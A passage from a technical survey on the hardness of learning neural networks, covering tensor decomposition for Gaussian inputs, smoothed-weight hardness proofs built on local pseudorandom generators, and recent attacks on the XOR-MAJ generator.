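No later paper appears to have settled this question for arbitrary input distributions fixed in advance. For Gaussian inputs, *Learning Positive Linear Combinations of ReLUs in Fully Polynomial Time* gives an algorithm that learns networks with one hidden layer and positive output weights in time polynomial in 1/ε. Among earlier algorithms that ran in time polynomial in the numbers of inputs and units, the best took time exponential in a power of 1/ε. The new algorithm first finds rough directions for the important hidden weight vectors, then refines them in rounds. Each round shrinks the angular error by a constant factor, so the number of rounds grows only logarithmically with 1/ε. Greater accuracy doesn't require a higher-degree polynomial, but the algorithm relies on knowing that the inputs are Gaussian.

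If an adversary chooses the weights, learning can be hard even when the inputs are fixed in advance. *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2024) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that networks with one hidden layer can be hard to learn even on Gaussian inputs, when the labels contain a small amount of Gaussian noise. The 2023 algorithm therefore relies on the weights being random as well as on the inputs being fixed first.

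Being close to a low-degree polynomial makes a network easier to learn, but it also limits which functions the network can compute. Other researchers have used layer-by-layer polynomial approximation to prove such limits. *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) considers constant-depth networks on inputs whose entries are 1 or −1, under assumptions about the activation and the weights. It shows that a polynomial whose degree is only a power of log n can approximate such a network with an error as small as one over any chosen polynomial in n. The paper uses this result to separate these networks from networks of logarithmic depth.

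In 2023, Daniely and colleagues suggested that random networks might be a rich family of deep models that algorithms can learn efficiently. Very few such families were known. *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (Daniely, 2026) proposes a different family, in which each example has many labels and each complex label is a simple function of simpler ones. In an image, "curved line" might help to determine "leaf". Daniely proves that SGD, training a residual network one layer at a time, can learn all the labels in polynomial time without knowing which ones are simple. Unlike the 2023 algorithm, it runs in time polynomial in 1/ε, and it can handle targets whose depth grows polynomially. However, the learner needs the intermediate labels during training, whereas a learner of random networks sees only the final output.

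## Gaussian inputs compared with Gaussian weights

The 2023 learning theorem covers every input distribution fixed before the weights are drawn. Theorists know much more about one of these, the standard Gaussian, in which the n coordinates of an input are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. This distribution has a symmetry that lets anyone randomise the direction of the weights without knowing them.

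### Rotating the inputs

Write the target as f(x) = g(Wᵀx), where the columns of W are the first-layer weight vectors and g contains the rest of the network, including biases and any later layers. Draw a uniformly random rotation matrix Q. Rotations preserve inner products, so

Wᵀx = (QW)ᵀ(Qx).

If x is standard Gaussian and Q is orthogonal, then Qx is also standard Gaussian. The pairs (Qx, f(x)) are therefore ordinary Gaussian examples from a network with weight matrix QW.

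Suppose some algorithm learns the target when its weights have a random orientation. A learner facing any fixed W can then draw a random rotation Q, apply it to the inputs, run the algorithm to get a predictor h, and answer h(Qx) on each new input x. This learner succeeds with the same probability as the original algorithm. With Gaussian inputs, an adversary therefore cannot make learning harder by choosing the orientation of the weights. The adversary can still choose g, the lengths of the weight vectors, and the angles between them.

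A rotation leaves the Gaussian input distribution unchanged and cannot alter the angles between weight vectors. Daniely and Vardi's change of coordinates also randomises those angles, but it has to distort the inputs to compensate.

A Gaussian weight matrix already has a uniformly random orientation, so with Gaussian inputs, assuming Gaussian weights matters only because it fixes the typical lengths of the weight vectors and the angles between them. With 10,000 input coordinates and a few hidden units, for example, the weight vectors are nearly perpendicular and their lengths differ by only about 1%. This case is favourable for learning because each hidden unit responds to its own, nearly independent part of the input.

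In one unfavourable case, the weight vectors of 20 hidden ReLUs are unit vectors spaced evenly around a circle in a plane, and their output weights alternate between 1 and −1 around the circle. On Gaussian inputs, the ReLUs' contributions cancel, leaving the network's output with zero correlation with every polynomial of degree below 10. Using more vectors raises this degree.

Two 2020 papers, one by Goel and colleagues and one by Diakonikolas and colleagues, show that adversarial weights can make depth-2 networks hard to learn on Gaussian inputs for correlational statistical query algorithms. These algorithms use only approximate averages of the label multiplied by functions of the input.

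### Learning by tensor decomposition

When the angles are favourable, averages of this kind reveal the weights. Awasthi, Tang and Vijayaraghavan (2021), in *Efficient Algorithms for Learning Depth-2 Neural Networks with General ReLU Activations*, use them to learn networks with one hidden layer. To see how, suppose first that there are no biases and that the weight vectors have length 1:

f(x) = a₁ relu(⟨w₁, x⟩) + … + a_m relu(⟨w_m, x⟩).

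Over Gaussian inputs, the average of f(x)(xxᵀ − I) is about 0.4 times the sum of the matrices a_i w_i w_iᵀ. This sum does not determine the weight vectors. In the plane with a₁ = a₂ = 1, for example, the weight vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) give the identity matrix, and so do (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6).

A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of indices, and that number is its order. Averaging f(x) against Hermite polynomials of degree 4 gives −0.4 times the order-4 tensor

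a₁ w₁⊗w₁⊗w₁⊗w₁ + … + a_m w_m⊗w_m⊗w_m⊗w_m,

where the entry of w⊗w⊗w⊗w at position (p, q, r, s) is the product of the corresponding four entries of w. This tensor tells the two pairs apart, since its first entry is 1 for one pair and about 0.54 for the other.

A classical method known as Jennrich's algorithm extracts the weight vectors with ordinary matrix algebra:

1. Choose a random n × n matrix of coefficients, and use it to add up the two-dimensional slices of the tensor. The result is a matrix A = WDWᵀ, where D is diagonal.
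2. Repeat this with fresh coefficients to get B = WEWᵀ, where E is also diagonal.
3. Multiply A by the pseudoinverse of B. If the weight vectors are linearly independent, the product is WDE⁻¹W⁺, where W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W. Its eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues are w₁, …, w_m, up to scale and sign.

Linear equations then give the output weights a_i, and the average of f(x)x settles the signs.

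Biases complicate the method because they can make a unit's coefficient zero. In the order-4 tensor, a unit with bias b has a coefficient proportional to b² − 1, which is zero if b is 1 or −1. In the order-3 tensor, the coefficient is proportional to b, which is zero if the unit has no bias. Awasthi and colleagues therefore decompose both tensors. For every b, at least one of |b| and |b² − 1| is 0.618 or more, so each unit with a moderate bias has a sizable coefficient in at least one of the two tensors.

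Units with very large biases are almost always on or almost always off, so on typical inputs each behaves like a linear function or like zero. The algorithm fits a single linear function to their sum rather than identifying each unit. This function adds at most two hidden units to the returned network.

The running time is polynomial in n, m, the inverse of the error, the size of the parameters and 1/s_min(W), where s_min(W) is the smallest singular value of W. It depends on s_min(W) because a finite sample gives only an approximate tensor, and small errors in the tensor can make weight vectors hard to recover when they are almost linearly dependent.

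Gaussian weight matrices easily meet this condition when there are few hidden units. If the columns are scaled to length 1, s_min(W) is about 1 − √(m/n), which is 0.9 for n = 10,000 inputs and m = 100 hidden units. Even when m = n, s_min(W) is above one over a polynomial with high probability, by the same theorem of Rudelson and Vershynin that Daniely and Vardi use to show that their hard inputs are short.

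For Gaussian inputs, tensor decomposition thus learns networks with one hidden layer and Gaussian weights in time polynomial in the inverse of the error, for as many hidden units as input coordinates. The 2023 learning theorem left open whether this was possible.

Janzamin, Sedghi and Anandkumar (2015), in *Beating the Perils of Non-Convexity*, introduced an earlier version of the method. It uses score functions instead of Hermite polynomials. These depend on derivatives of the input density, so the method also applies to other input distributions. Awasthi and colleagues note that the score function is hard to compute for most distributions, and that the analysis assumes smoothness and symmetry that the ReLU lacks. Later algorithms handled ReLUs, but only without biases.

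These theorems guarantee polynomial time, but the algorithms can still require a lot of computation, since an order-4 tensor has 10¹² entries when there are 1,000 inputs. Gradient descent can need far fewer examples in simple cases. Montanari and Wang (2026), in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, study targets that depend on a fixed number of hidden directions. In one example, the label is ⟨θ, x⟩² for an unknown unit vector θ, and the learner trains a single neuron. They predict that gradient descent from a random start finds θ with about 6n examples, and simulations with up to 4,000 inputs agree. The best known efficient algorithm starts to detect θ at n/2 examples, and researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can detect it with fewer.

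### More hidden units than inputs

If m exceeds n, the weight vectors cannot be linearly independent, but the tensor products of each vector with itself may be. The symmetric matrices w_i w_iᵀ, for example, lie in a space of dimension n(n + 1)/2, so up to that many of them can be independent. Awasthi and colleagues therefore take higher-order tensors and treat each pair, triple or longer group of indices as a single index.

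For any constant ℓ, this method handles nearly nˡ/ℓ! hidden units, using tensors of order up to 2ℓ + 2. With 100 inputs and ℓ = 2, the limit is 4,999 units. The proof covers weights with added Gaussian noise, which includes Gaussian weights, because a Gaussian draw is the sum of two independent Gaussian draws with smaller variance.

An earlier theorem seems to contradict this result. Mondelli and Montanari (2018), in *On the Connection Between Learning Two-Layer Neural Networks and Tensor Decomposition*, also assume Gaussian inputs and random weights. They draw m Gaussian vectors, subtract the average vector from each, and scale the results to length 1. The network adds up m hidden units with the activation

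σ(z) = a₀ + a₁z + a₃z³.

For any δ > 0, the theorem covers widths from n^(3/2+δ) to n^(2−δ). With n = 10,000 inputs and δ close to zero, that is roughly one million to 100 million hidden units. Under a conjecture about tensor decomposition, every polynomial-time learner of a certain kind has a squared error close to the variance of the labels, which is the error of always predicting the average label.

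The proof starts from the order-3 tensor T, the sum of the terms w_i⊗w_i⊗w_i. T is enough to compute the label of any input, because the cubic part of the network depends on the weights only through T and the linear part depends only on the sum of the weight vectors. Adding up the entries of T whose first two indices agree gives that sum. A learner's output could therefore be computed from T alone.

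Mondelli and Montanari conjecture that, for m above n^(3/2+δ), no polynomial-time algorithm can use T to find a vector with non-negligible correlation to any of the hidden weight vectors. If so, all the weight vectors the learner returns are nearly uncorrelated with the true ones. The remaining step is to prove that a network with such weights predicts no better than a constant.

The theorem applies only to learners that return a network of the same form as the target. The paper's abstract states the conclusion for all polynomial-time learners, but the conclusion is false for improper learners, which can return other kinds of function. The target is a cubic polynomial in n variables, which has (n + 3)(n + 2)(n + 1)/6 coefficients. An improper learner can solve for these coefficients using one linear equation per labelled example. With 100 inputs, 176,851 equations give the exact function.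 The theorem is therefore evidence that the weights are hard to find, whereas Daniely and Vardi's theorem shows that the labels are hard to predict.

The number of units that can be learned also depends on the activation function. With a cubic activation, every Hermite average above degree 3 is zero, so no amount of data reveals a higher-order tensor. A ReLU has nonzero averages of every even degree, which is why Awasthi and colleagues can learn networks with far more than n^1.5 units.

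| Activation | Tensors that the labels reveal | Finding Gaussian weight vectors |
|---|---|---|
| z² | Order 2 | Impossible, since different sets of vectors give the same matrix |
| a₀ + a₁z + a₃z³ | Orders 1 and 3 | Efficient up to about n^1.5 units, conjectured hard from there to n² |
| ReLU without biases | Orders 1, 2, 4, 6, … | Efficient up to any fixed power of n, apart from signs |

Mondelli and Montanari also used stochastic gradient descent to train networks of the same form as the target, with five million examples, 50 inputs and an S-shaped activation. They tried 50, 350 and 2,500 hidden units, or n, about n^1.5 and n², where n is the number of inputs. Learning became harder as the width grew, and the trained network predicted well only when it had recovered the target's weights. This fits the theorem, but three widths at a single input dimension are weak evidence about growth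 rates.

### How firm the tensor conjecture is

In principle, T determines its components for m up to about n², but no known polynomial-time algorithm finds them beyond about n^1.5. *Average-Case Complexity of Tensor Decomposition for Low-Degree Polynomials* (Wein, 2022) gives evidence that no such algorithm exists. It considers all estimators that are polynomials of limited degree in the tensor's entries, a class that covers many spectral and iterative methods. Polynomials of degree proportional to log n give accurate estimates when m is below n^1.5, but above that threshold even polynomials whose degree is some small power of n do no better than a constant guess.

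Wein's setting differs slightly from Mondelli and Montanari's. The components have entries of 1 or −1, one component is slightly larger than the rest, and the task is to find it. He points out that the evidence applies only to tensors with some noise. Without noise, the other components contribute only whole numbers to the tensor's entries, so if the larger component has weight 1.1, for example, the fractional parts reveal it. The tensor in Mondelli and Montanari's conjecture has no noise, so an algorithm that depends on exact arithmetic could still refute the conjecture. Wein (2025), in *Computational Complexity of Statistics*, surveys the successes of such degree bounds and known counterexamples, and warns against overconfidence.

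According to *Overcomplete Tensor Decomposition via Koszul-Young Flattenings* (2024), known algorithms for order-3 tensors handle about n^1.5 components when these are random, but only about n when they are generic, meaning that they avoid exact coincidences but need not look random. This difference disappears at order 4, where algorithms for generic components already match the lower bounds for random ones.

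### Wide random targets and scarce data

A separate line of work uses methods from statistical physics to study how well any learner could do with a limited sample. The target is called the teacher and the learner the student. In *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (2025), the teacher has independent random weights, the inputs are Gaussian, the width is proportional to n, and the number of examples is proportional to n². The number of examples is therefore comparable to the number of weights, and both are around a million when n = 1,000 and there are 1,000 hidden units.

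The main quantity is the Bayes-optimal error, which is the error of an ideal student who knows the weight distribution and has unlimited computing time. This student averages the predictions of all possible weight matrices in proportion to their probability given the data.

*Bayes-optimal learning of an extensive-width neural network from quadratically many samples* (2024) gives an exact formula for this error when the activation is z². Learning is computationally easy in this case if the labels are exact. The target depends on the weights only through a symmetric n × n matrix, so linear regression can recover that matrix from n(n + 1)/2 examples.

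With other activations, the student's error can drop abruptly as the number of examples grows. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues developed an approximate theory for general activations and weight distributions in *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation* (2025). With few examples, the ideal student learns only certain combinations of the teacher's weights. Its error falls slowly as data accumulate and doesn't depend on whether the weights are Gaussian. Past a threshold, the student's hidden units align with the teacher's, and the error becomes much smaller and depends on the weight distribution. Barbier and colleagues warn that practical algorithms may be unable to find this solution.

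Such a difficulty would be compatible with the tensor algorithms, because it concerns learners with about n² examples. Awasthi and colleagues allow any polynomial number of examples and can recover the hidden units of a ReLU teacher from a larger sample. Daniely and Vardi's theorem is stronger in this respect, since extra data do not help with their hard inputs.

Nguyen (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, analysed teachers whose hidden features differ in strength, falling off as a power law with exponent β > 1/2. The ideal student learns the features one after another as the number of examples N grows. Its error shrinks like N^(1/(2β) − 1) while it is still learning new features, and like 1/N once it is only refining known ones. For β = 1, four times as much data halves the error in the first regime and cuts it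 to a quarter in the second. These laws describe the best error the data allow, which a fast algorithm may not reach. Nguyen derives them by a heuristic argument, checks them numerically, and extends the analysis to two hidden layers.

### Hard networks on Gaussian inputs

Daniely and Vardi's 2021 paper, *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning*, proves that depth-3 ReLU networks are hard to learn even on Gaussian inputs, assuming that local pseudorandom generators exist. These generators stretch a short random string into a longer one that looks random, with each output bit depending on only a constant number of input bits.

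The proof converts a hard problem about bits into one about Gaussian inputs. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022), in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, explain the conversion, which works as follows when the original inputs are uniformly random bits:

1. Replace each bit by a number with a random Gaussian magnitude, positive if the bit is 1 and negative if it is 0. The new input z is exactly standard Gaussian.
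2. Let the first layer of the new network recover the bits. ReLUs cannot jump from 0 to 1, so they compute a steep ramp, which is wrong only when a coordinate is very close to zero.
3. Subtract a penalty that is large whenever some coordinate falls on the ramp, and apply a ReLU to the result. The output is then 0 on every such input.

The penalty does not depend on the secret function, so anyone with the old label can compute the new one. The ramps don't have to be extremely steep, because if each covers the interval from −1/(10n) to 1/(10n), the probability that at least one of the n coordinates falls on a ramp is at most 8%.

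The 2021 theorem needs two hidden layers and another ReLU at the output, which some papers count as a third hidden layer. Chen and colleagues remove the output ReLU. Their cryptographic version assumes that learning with rounding is hard. In this problem, one must distinguish rounded values of a secret linear function, taken modulo some number, from random values.

They also prove unconditionally that any statistical query algorithm, which sees only approximate averages over the data, needs more than polynomially many queries or extremely precise answers. Vempala and Wilmes had shown that no such bound can hold for a family in which any two functions differ on almost every input. Their result does not rule out a bound for the converted networks, because any two of these networks agree on a sizeable fraction of inputs.

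For one hidden layer, *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* uses a different construction, which starts from continuous learning with errors. In this problem, a unit vector w is drawn uniformly at random, and each Gaussian input x is paired with the fractional part of γ⟨w, x⟩ after slight noise is added. The task is to distinguish these numbers from uniformly random ones. When γ is at least 2√n, an efficient solution would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for approximating the shortest vector in a lattice. *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE & Applications to Learning Gaussian Mixtures* (2022) shows that ordinary learning with errors can replace this lattice assumption.

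The target network computes a triangular wave of γ⟨w, x⟩, which rises and falls once per unit. With 10,000 inputs, γ is at least 200, so a typical input lies many periods away from zero. An estimate of w that is off by a hundredth of a radian is useless for prediction because it shifts γ⟨w, x⟩ by about two periods. The learner gets almost no signal until its estimate is accurate to about a thousandth of a radian. The low-order tensors don't help, because averaging over so many periods makes them nearly zero.

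Any network that reproduces the wave from −R to R needs enough ReLUs to form all its corners, and the paper uses 4R + 2. For γ = 200 and R = 1,200, that is 4,802 hidden units, and only about two inputs in a billion fall outside the range. The units all have the same weight vector, γw, and differ only in their biases and output weights. Some output weights must be positive and others negative for the wave to rise and fall, so this does not conflict with the 2026 algorithm for positive combinations of ReLUs. The paper leaves open whether a fragile algorithm could learn such networks when the label noise is exponentially small.

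All these lower bounds hold for a random direction. The one-hidden-layer result already uses a random w, and the rotation argument gives the depth-3 networks a random orientation without making them easier to learn. *Quantum advantage for learning shallow neural networks with natural data distributions* (Lewis, Gilboa and McClean, 2025) proves a related result for a single unit that computes a periodic function of ⟨w, x⟩. If the inputs are Gaussian and w is a uniformly random vector of length R, gradient methods with limited precision need a number of gradient evaluations exponential in the smaller of n and R².

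A random direction involves much less randomness than a random weight matrix. The one-hidden-layer construction repeats one vector thousands of times, and the ramps in the depth-3 networks also require several first-layer units with parallel weight vectors, but independent Gaussian vectors are parallel with probability zero. Daniely and Vardi note that their 2021 results do not imply their 2020 theorem on random weights, and Daniely and colleagues stress that none of the earlier hardness results for specific input distributions covers non-degenerate weights.

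## Small random noise on the weights is not the same as random weights

Smoothed analysis of a neural network assumes that an adversary picks every weight and a small random error then shifts each one. This is a middle case between weights chosen entirely by an adversary and weights drawn entirely at random. Spielman and Teng introduced smoothed analysis to explain why the simplex algorithm for linear programming is usually fast, although contrived inputs can make it slow. In *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks*, Daniely and colleagues apply it to neural networks and prove that small random shifts in the weights do not make depth-3 networks easy to learn, even on Gaussian inputs.

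### Learning with smoothed weights

The input distribution D is fixed in advance, and the learner may know it. The task then runs as follows:

1. An adversary picks all the weights and biases of a network, each at most B in absolute value, along with a noise level τ and an error target ε.
2. Each parameter receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation τ.
3. The learner sees examples with inputs from D and labels from the noisy network.
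4. With probability at least 3/4 over the noise and its own randomness, the learner must return a predictor with squared error at most ε.

An efficient learner may take time polynomial in the number of inputs and parameters, B, 1/ε and 1/τ. Including 1/τ stops the adversary from making the noise negligible, because the learner could take exponential time if τ = 2⁻ⁿ. The interesting noise levels are therefore polynomially small, such as 1/n⁵.

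A learner that handles every network also handles networks with smoothed weights. A learner that handles smoothed weights also handles Gaussian weights, because the adversary may set every parameter to zero, leaving only the noise. Hardness for Gaussian weights therefore implies hardness for smoothed weights, which implies worst-case hardness. A hardness result for smoothed weights is thus stronger than a worst-case one, but it does not imply that random networks are hard to learn.

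Noise removes exact coincidences from the weights. If two hidden units have the same weight vector, for example, the smallest singular value of the weight matrix is zero, and tensor decomposition cannot separate the units. After noise, the two vectors differ. For any d × d matrix plus Gaussian noise of size τ, a theorem by Sankar, Spielman and Teng bounds the smallest singular value:

Pr[ s_min ≤ t ] ≤ 2.35 · t√d / τ.

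With d = 10,000, s_min falls below τ/10,000 with probability at most 2.4%. Smoothed weights are therefore almost always non-degenerate, which here means that the smallest singular value of every weight matrix is at least one over some polynomial in d.

### Hardness at depth 3 and depth 2

Assuming that local pseudorandom generators exist, Daniely and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm learns depth-3 ReLU networks with smoothed weights on standard Gaussian inputs. These networks have two hidden layers and a further ReLU on the output. The earlier depth-3 theorem without noise uses the same assumption.

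Networks with non-degenerate weights are also hard to learn, because an algorithm that learned every such network would also learn almost every smoothed one, which the theorem rules out. The bound on s_min above is for square matrices, so the proof first adds idle units to each hidden layer until the layer has as many units as there are inputs.

Another theorem in the paper concerns depth-2 networks, again with a ReLU on the output, where noise is added to both the weights and the inputs. Each of the d input coordinates starts as a bit that is 0 with probability 1/√d and 1 otherwise, and then receives Gaussian noise of size ω. Learning remains hard even if the algorithm's running time can grow polynomially with 1/τ and 1/ω.

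These theorems do not contradict the tensor algorithms for depth-2 networks on Gaussian inputs, which assume an output without a ReLU. Daniely and colleagues list the cases in between as unresolved. For Gaussian inputs and non-degenerate weights, the open cases are depth-2 networks with an output ReLU and depth-3 networks without one. For smoothed weights and inputs, the open case is depth-2 networks without an output ReLU.

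### How a local pseudorandom generator works

A local pseudorandom generator computes each output bit from k bits of a secret random n-bit seed, where k is a constant. A public list gives the positions to read for each output bit, and a fixed rule P, called the predicate, combines the bits at those positions. Theorists call each entry of the list a hyperedge and the whole list a hypergraph. Oded Goldreich proposed functions of this type in 2000.

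One small predicate, which Fu, Li and colleagues, in *Bit-fixing Correlation Attacks on Goldreich’s Pseudorandom Generators*, credit to Mossel and colleagues, reads five bits:

P(a, b, c, d, e) = a ⊕ b ⊕ c ⊕ (d ∧ e),

where ⊕ is exclusive-or and ∧ is "and". Take the seed 10110010. The hyperedge (2, 5, 7, 1, 4) reads the bits 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and gives 0 ⊕ 0 ⊕ 1 ⊕ 1 = 0. The hyperedge (1, 6, 2, 3, 5) reads 1, 0, 0, 1, 0 and gives 1.

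If the predicate is exclusive-or alone, every output is a linear equation in the seed, so Gaussian elimination finds the seed. Tan and Vasudevan (2025) point out in *Improved Search-to-Decision Reduction for Random Local Functions* that the majority of three bits fails for a different reason. Two outputs that share one seed bit agree with probability 5/8, whereas two coin flips agree with probability 1/2. Such a pair is likely to appear among only about √n random outputs.

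The hardness theorems assume that for every power s > 1, some constant k and some predicate produce nˢ output bits that look random from an n-bit seed. With s = 3, a seed of 1,000 bits would yield a billion outputs. More precisely, the hypergraph is random and public, and no polynomial-time algorithm can tell the outputs from coin flips with an advantage above 1/3. The advantage is the difference between the probabilities that the algorithm answers "generator" in the two cases. It cannot be negligible, as cryptographers usually require, because a random hypergraph contains the same hyperedge twice with probability one over a polynomial, and the two outputs then always agree.

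### How secure these generators look in 2026

Tan and Vasudevan strengthen the case for the assumption by deriving it from a more basic one, that the seed is hard to recover. They show how to turn a distinguisher into an algorithm that finds a matching seed:

1. Pick two seed positions, say 1 and 7.
2. Wherever the hypergraph mentions either position, replace it with 1 or 7 at random.
3. Run the distinguisher on the changed hypergraph and the original outputs.

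The outputs still fit the changed hypergraph if the two seed bits are equal, but otherwise some of them no longer fit, which moves the data one small step closer to pure noise. By repeating this enough times at random stages of the process, we can use the distinguisher's answers to work out which seed bits are equal. If the distinguisher has a constant advantage, the method needs about n² times as many outputs as the distinguisher, up to logarithmic factors. So if n³ outputs were distinguishable from coin flips, we could recover a seed from slightly more than n⁵ outputs. An earlier reduction by Applebaum needed about n⁹ outputs and worked only for predicates with an input bit whose flip always changes the output.

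Each k also supports only a limited number of outputs. Tan and Vasudevan cite an algorithm that recovers the seed for any predicate on k bits from about n^(⌊2k/3⌋/2) · log n outputs. The five-bit predicate above therefore cannot safely produce more than about n^1.5 outputs, and larger powers of n require a larger k.

The leading candidate for higher powers is XOR-MAJ, which combines the exclusive-or of *a* bits with the majority of *b* others. Applebaum and Lovett conjectured that *a* ≥ 5*s* and *b* > 36*s* are enough for *n*ˢ outputs. For *n*³ outputs, *a* is then at least 15 and *b* at least 109, so *k* = *a* + *b* is at least 124.

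Several attacks on XOR-MAJ appeared in 2026. The attack in *Attacks on Goldreich’s Pseudorandom Generators by Grouping and Solving* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) relies on a majority being easier to predict when some of its inputs are known. The majority of three random bits is 1 with probability 1/2, but this rises to 3/4 if one of the bits is known to be 1. The attack groups outputs that share seed bits, guesses that the shared bits are all 1, and treats the outputs as linear equations that are occasionally wrong. It broke a 256-bit instance from a cryptographic protocol in 71 hours on 14 processor cores. Against Applebaum and Lovett's parameters it takes about 2^(0.82n) steps, fewer than the 2ⁿ of brute force but still exponential.

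*On the Common Bias of Majorities* (D'Antona, Méaux and Ünal, 2026) gives polynomial-time attacks on majorities that read a constant fraction of the seed. The attacks have advantage about n^(−n/b), where b is the number of bits each majority reads. For n = 10,000 and b = 109 this is about 10⁻³⁶⁷, so the attacks are no threat when b is constant.

Hair and Sahai (2026), in *Expanding Codes with Polynomial Stretch*, refute the conjecture that XOR-MAJ is secure on every hypergraph with strong expansion, meaning that any small set of outputs depends on almost as many different seed positions as possible. Using a code construction that an OpenAI model discovered, they build hypergraphs with nearly perfect expansion on which a polynomial-time test recognises XOR-MAJ outputs. The attack does not cover random hypergraphs, which the learning theorems use. Hair and Sahai conjecture that XOR-MAJ on random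 hypergraphs resists even some attacks that take more than polynomial time, and they base an encryption scheme on this. Still, strong expansion had been a main reason for believing these generators are secure, and it is no longer sufficient evidence.

Sum-of-squares, a family of convex optimisation methods, also fails against random instances. In *Strongly Refuting Random CSP without Literals*, Chan, d'Orsi and Xu (2026) determine when it can refute random constraints without negated variables, the form a local generator produces. For XOR-MAJ with 15 bits in the exclusive-or and n³ outputs, their lower bound implies that sum-of-squares needs polynomials of degree about n^0.7, and so far more than polynomial time. As with K-SAT, this is evidence about only one family of methods, and the assumption remains unproven.

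### A network with room for error

The proof builds a network that hides the seed in its weights and computes the generator's output bit from an encoded hyperedge. The method comes from *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning*, but in the smoothed version the network must still work when small random noise is added to every parameter.

A hyperedge with k positions becomes k blocks of n bits. Each block is all ones except for a 0 at the position to be read. With n = 4 and k = 2, the hyperedge (3, 1) becomes 1101 0111.

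Let the seed be 1001 and let P be the exclusive-or of two bits, which is useless as a generator but keeps the example short. The output is 1 if the two bits read are (0, 1) or (1, 0), and the network has one neuron for each of these patterns. To test for (0, 1), a neuron checks that the first block's 0 is not at a position where the seed is 1, and that the second block's 0 is not at a position where the seed is 0. In other words, positions 1 and 4 of the first block and positions 2 and 3 of the second must all contain ones. If q bits must all be 1, the neuron's input is

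3 · (number of these bits that are 1) − 3q + 2.

This is 2 if all the bits are 1 and at most −1 otherwise. In the example, q = 4.

| Hyperedge | Seed bits read | Output of P | Input to the (0, 1) neuron | Input to the (1, 0) neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 0, 1 | 1 | 2 | −4 |
| (1, 2) | 1, 0 | 1 | −4 | 2 |
| (3, 2) | 0, 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| (1, 4) | 1, 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

For a general predicate, at most 2ᵏ such neurons are enough, which is a constant. They sit in the second hidden layer. The first hidden layer turns Gaussian inputs into bits with steep ramps, as in the earlier construction. Other neurons in the second layer become active if the bits do not encode any hyperedge or if an input coordinate falls on a ramp. The output neuron computes

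relu(1 − the sum of all outputs from the second hidden layer).

The result is 1 if no neuron in the second layer is active, and 0 if at least one of them receives an input of 2 or more.

Now add the noise. Daniely and colleagues choose τ so small that, with high probability, no neuron's input moves by more than 1/2 and no parameter by more than 1/10. An input of at most −1 then stays at or below −1/2, so that neuron still outputs exactly 0. An input of at least 2 stays at or above 3/2. The output neuron's bias, originally 1, becomes some number b̂ between 0.9 and 1.1, and its weights, originally −1, end up between −1.1 and −0.9. If any neuron in the second layer receives at least 3/2, the output neuron's input is at most

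1.1 − 0.9 × 1.5 = −0.25,

so the network outputs exactly 0. If no neuron is active, it outputs exactly b̂.

The ReLU on the output is essential to this argument. The exact strength of an active neuron depends on the secret weights, so no one can compute it without the seed. The output ReLU maps all these unknown strengths to the same label, 0.

Each ramp has a slope of about n², so an error of τ in its threshold can change the recovered bit by about n²τ. The noise must therefore be far below 1/n². Noise of size one over a larger polynomial in n is small enough, and the definition allows it.

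### Labelling the examples without knowing the seed

To attack a generator, the reduction receives a list of random hyperedges, each with one bit attached, and has to decide whether the bits are generator outputs or coin flips. It turns the list into training examples for the supposed learner, after drawing the noise for every parameter itself. The only parameters it does not know are those of the pattern neurons, whose weights are 3 or 0 (plus known noise) depending on the seed. It produces each example as follows:

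1. Draw kn bits, each of which is 0 with probability 1/n.
2. If they happen to encode a hyperedge, replace it with the next one from the list. Both are uniformly random, so the distribution does not change.
3. Replace each bit by a Gaussian number from the matching side of a threshold, and add further Gaussian coordinates until there are n² in total. The input is now exactly standard Gaussian.
4. If the bits encode no hyperedge, or some coordinate lies on a ramp, label the input 0. Otherwise, label it 0 if the attached bit is 1, and b̂ if the attached bit is 0.

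The neurons that detect ramps may be partly active when a coordinate lies just beside a ramp. The reduction can calculate their effect on the label because their weights do not depend on the seed.

The reduction measures the learner's squared error on n³ fresh examples and compares it with a cutoff of 2/n. If the bits came from the generator, all the labels match the noisy network with high probability, so the learner should achieve an error of at most 1/n. If the bits are coin flips, even the best prediction on an input that encodes a hyperedge, b̂/2, has an expected squared error of b̂²/4. About a fraction e⁻ᵏ of inputs encode a hyperedge, so the average error is at least roughly e⁻ᵏ/4, a constant that exceeds the cutoff for large n.

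In the depth-2 theorem, the network does not need the layer of ramps because its inputs are already close to bits. Daniely and colleagues allow the weight noise to move each neuron's input by up to 1/4 and the input noise to move it by up to another 1/4, and the rest of the argument is the same. Because ω is small, the noisy inputs stay close to strings of zeros and ones, so the smoothing does not make their distribution Gaussian.

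### Why larger noise breaks the construction

The construction works because the difference between −1 and 2 is large compared with the effect of the noise. Suppose a pattern neuron receives 11,000 bits, nearly all of them ones, and the first layer has no noise. Independent noise on the neuron's weights then shifts its input by a typical amount of about 105τ. For τ = 0.001 the shift is about 0.1, which is too small to cause errors. For τ = 0.01 it is about 1, and the neuron often makes mistakes. If the noise is as large as the weights, with τ = 3, the shift is about 315, far larger than the gap of 3.

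Replacing all the weights with fresh Gaussian draws removes the seed from the network. The labels would then not depend on the generator, so a learner that succeeded on them would not help attack it.

Daniely and Vardi's 2020 proof avoids this problem with a change of coordinates that distorts the inputs. That change cannot be used here because the inputs must stay standard Gaussian, and the rotations that preserve this distribution also preserve the careful arrangement of the weight vectors.

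### Non-degenerate weights include much more than random ones

Square Gaussian matrices are non-degenerate with high probability, so an algorithm that learned every non-degenerate network would also learn nearly every random one. But hardness for non-degenerate networks does not imply hardness for random ones, because it shows only that each efficient algorithm fails on some non-degenerate network, and such failures may all be on networks that a random draw would almost never produce.

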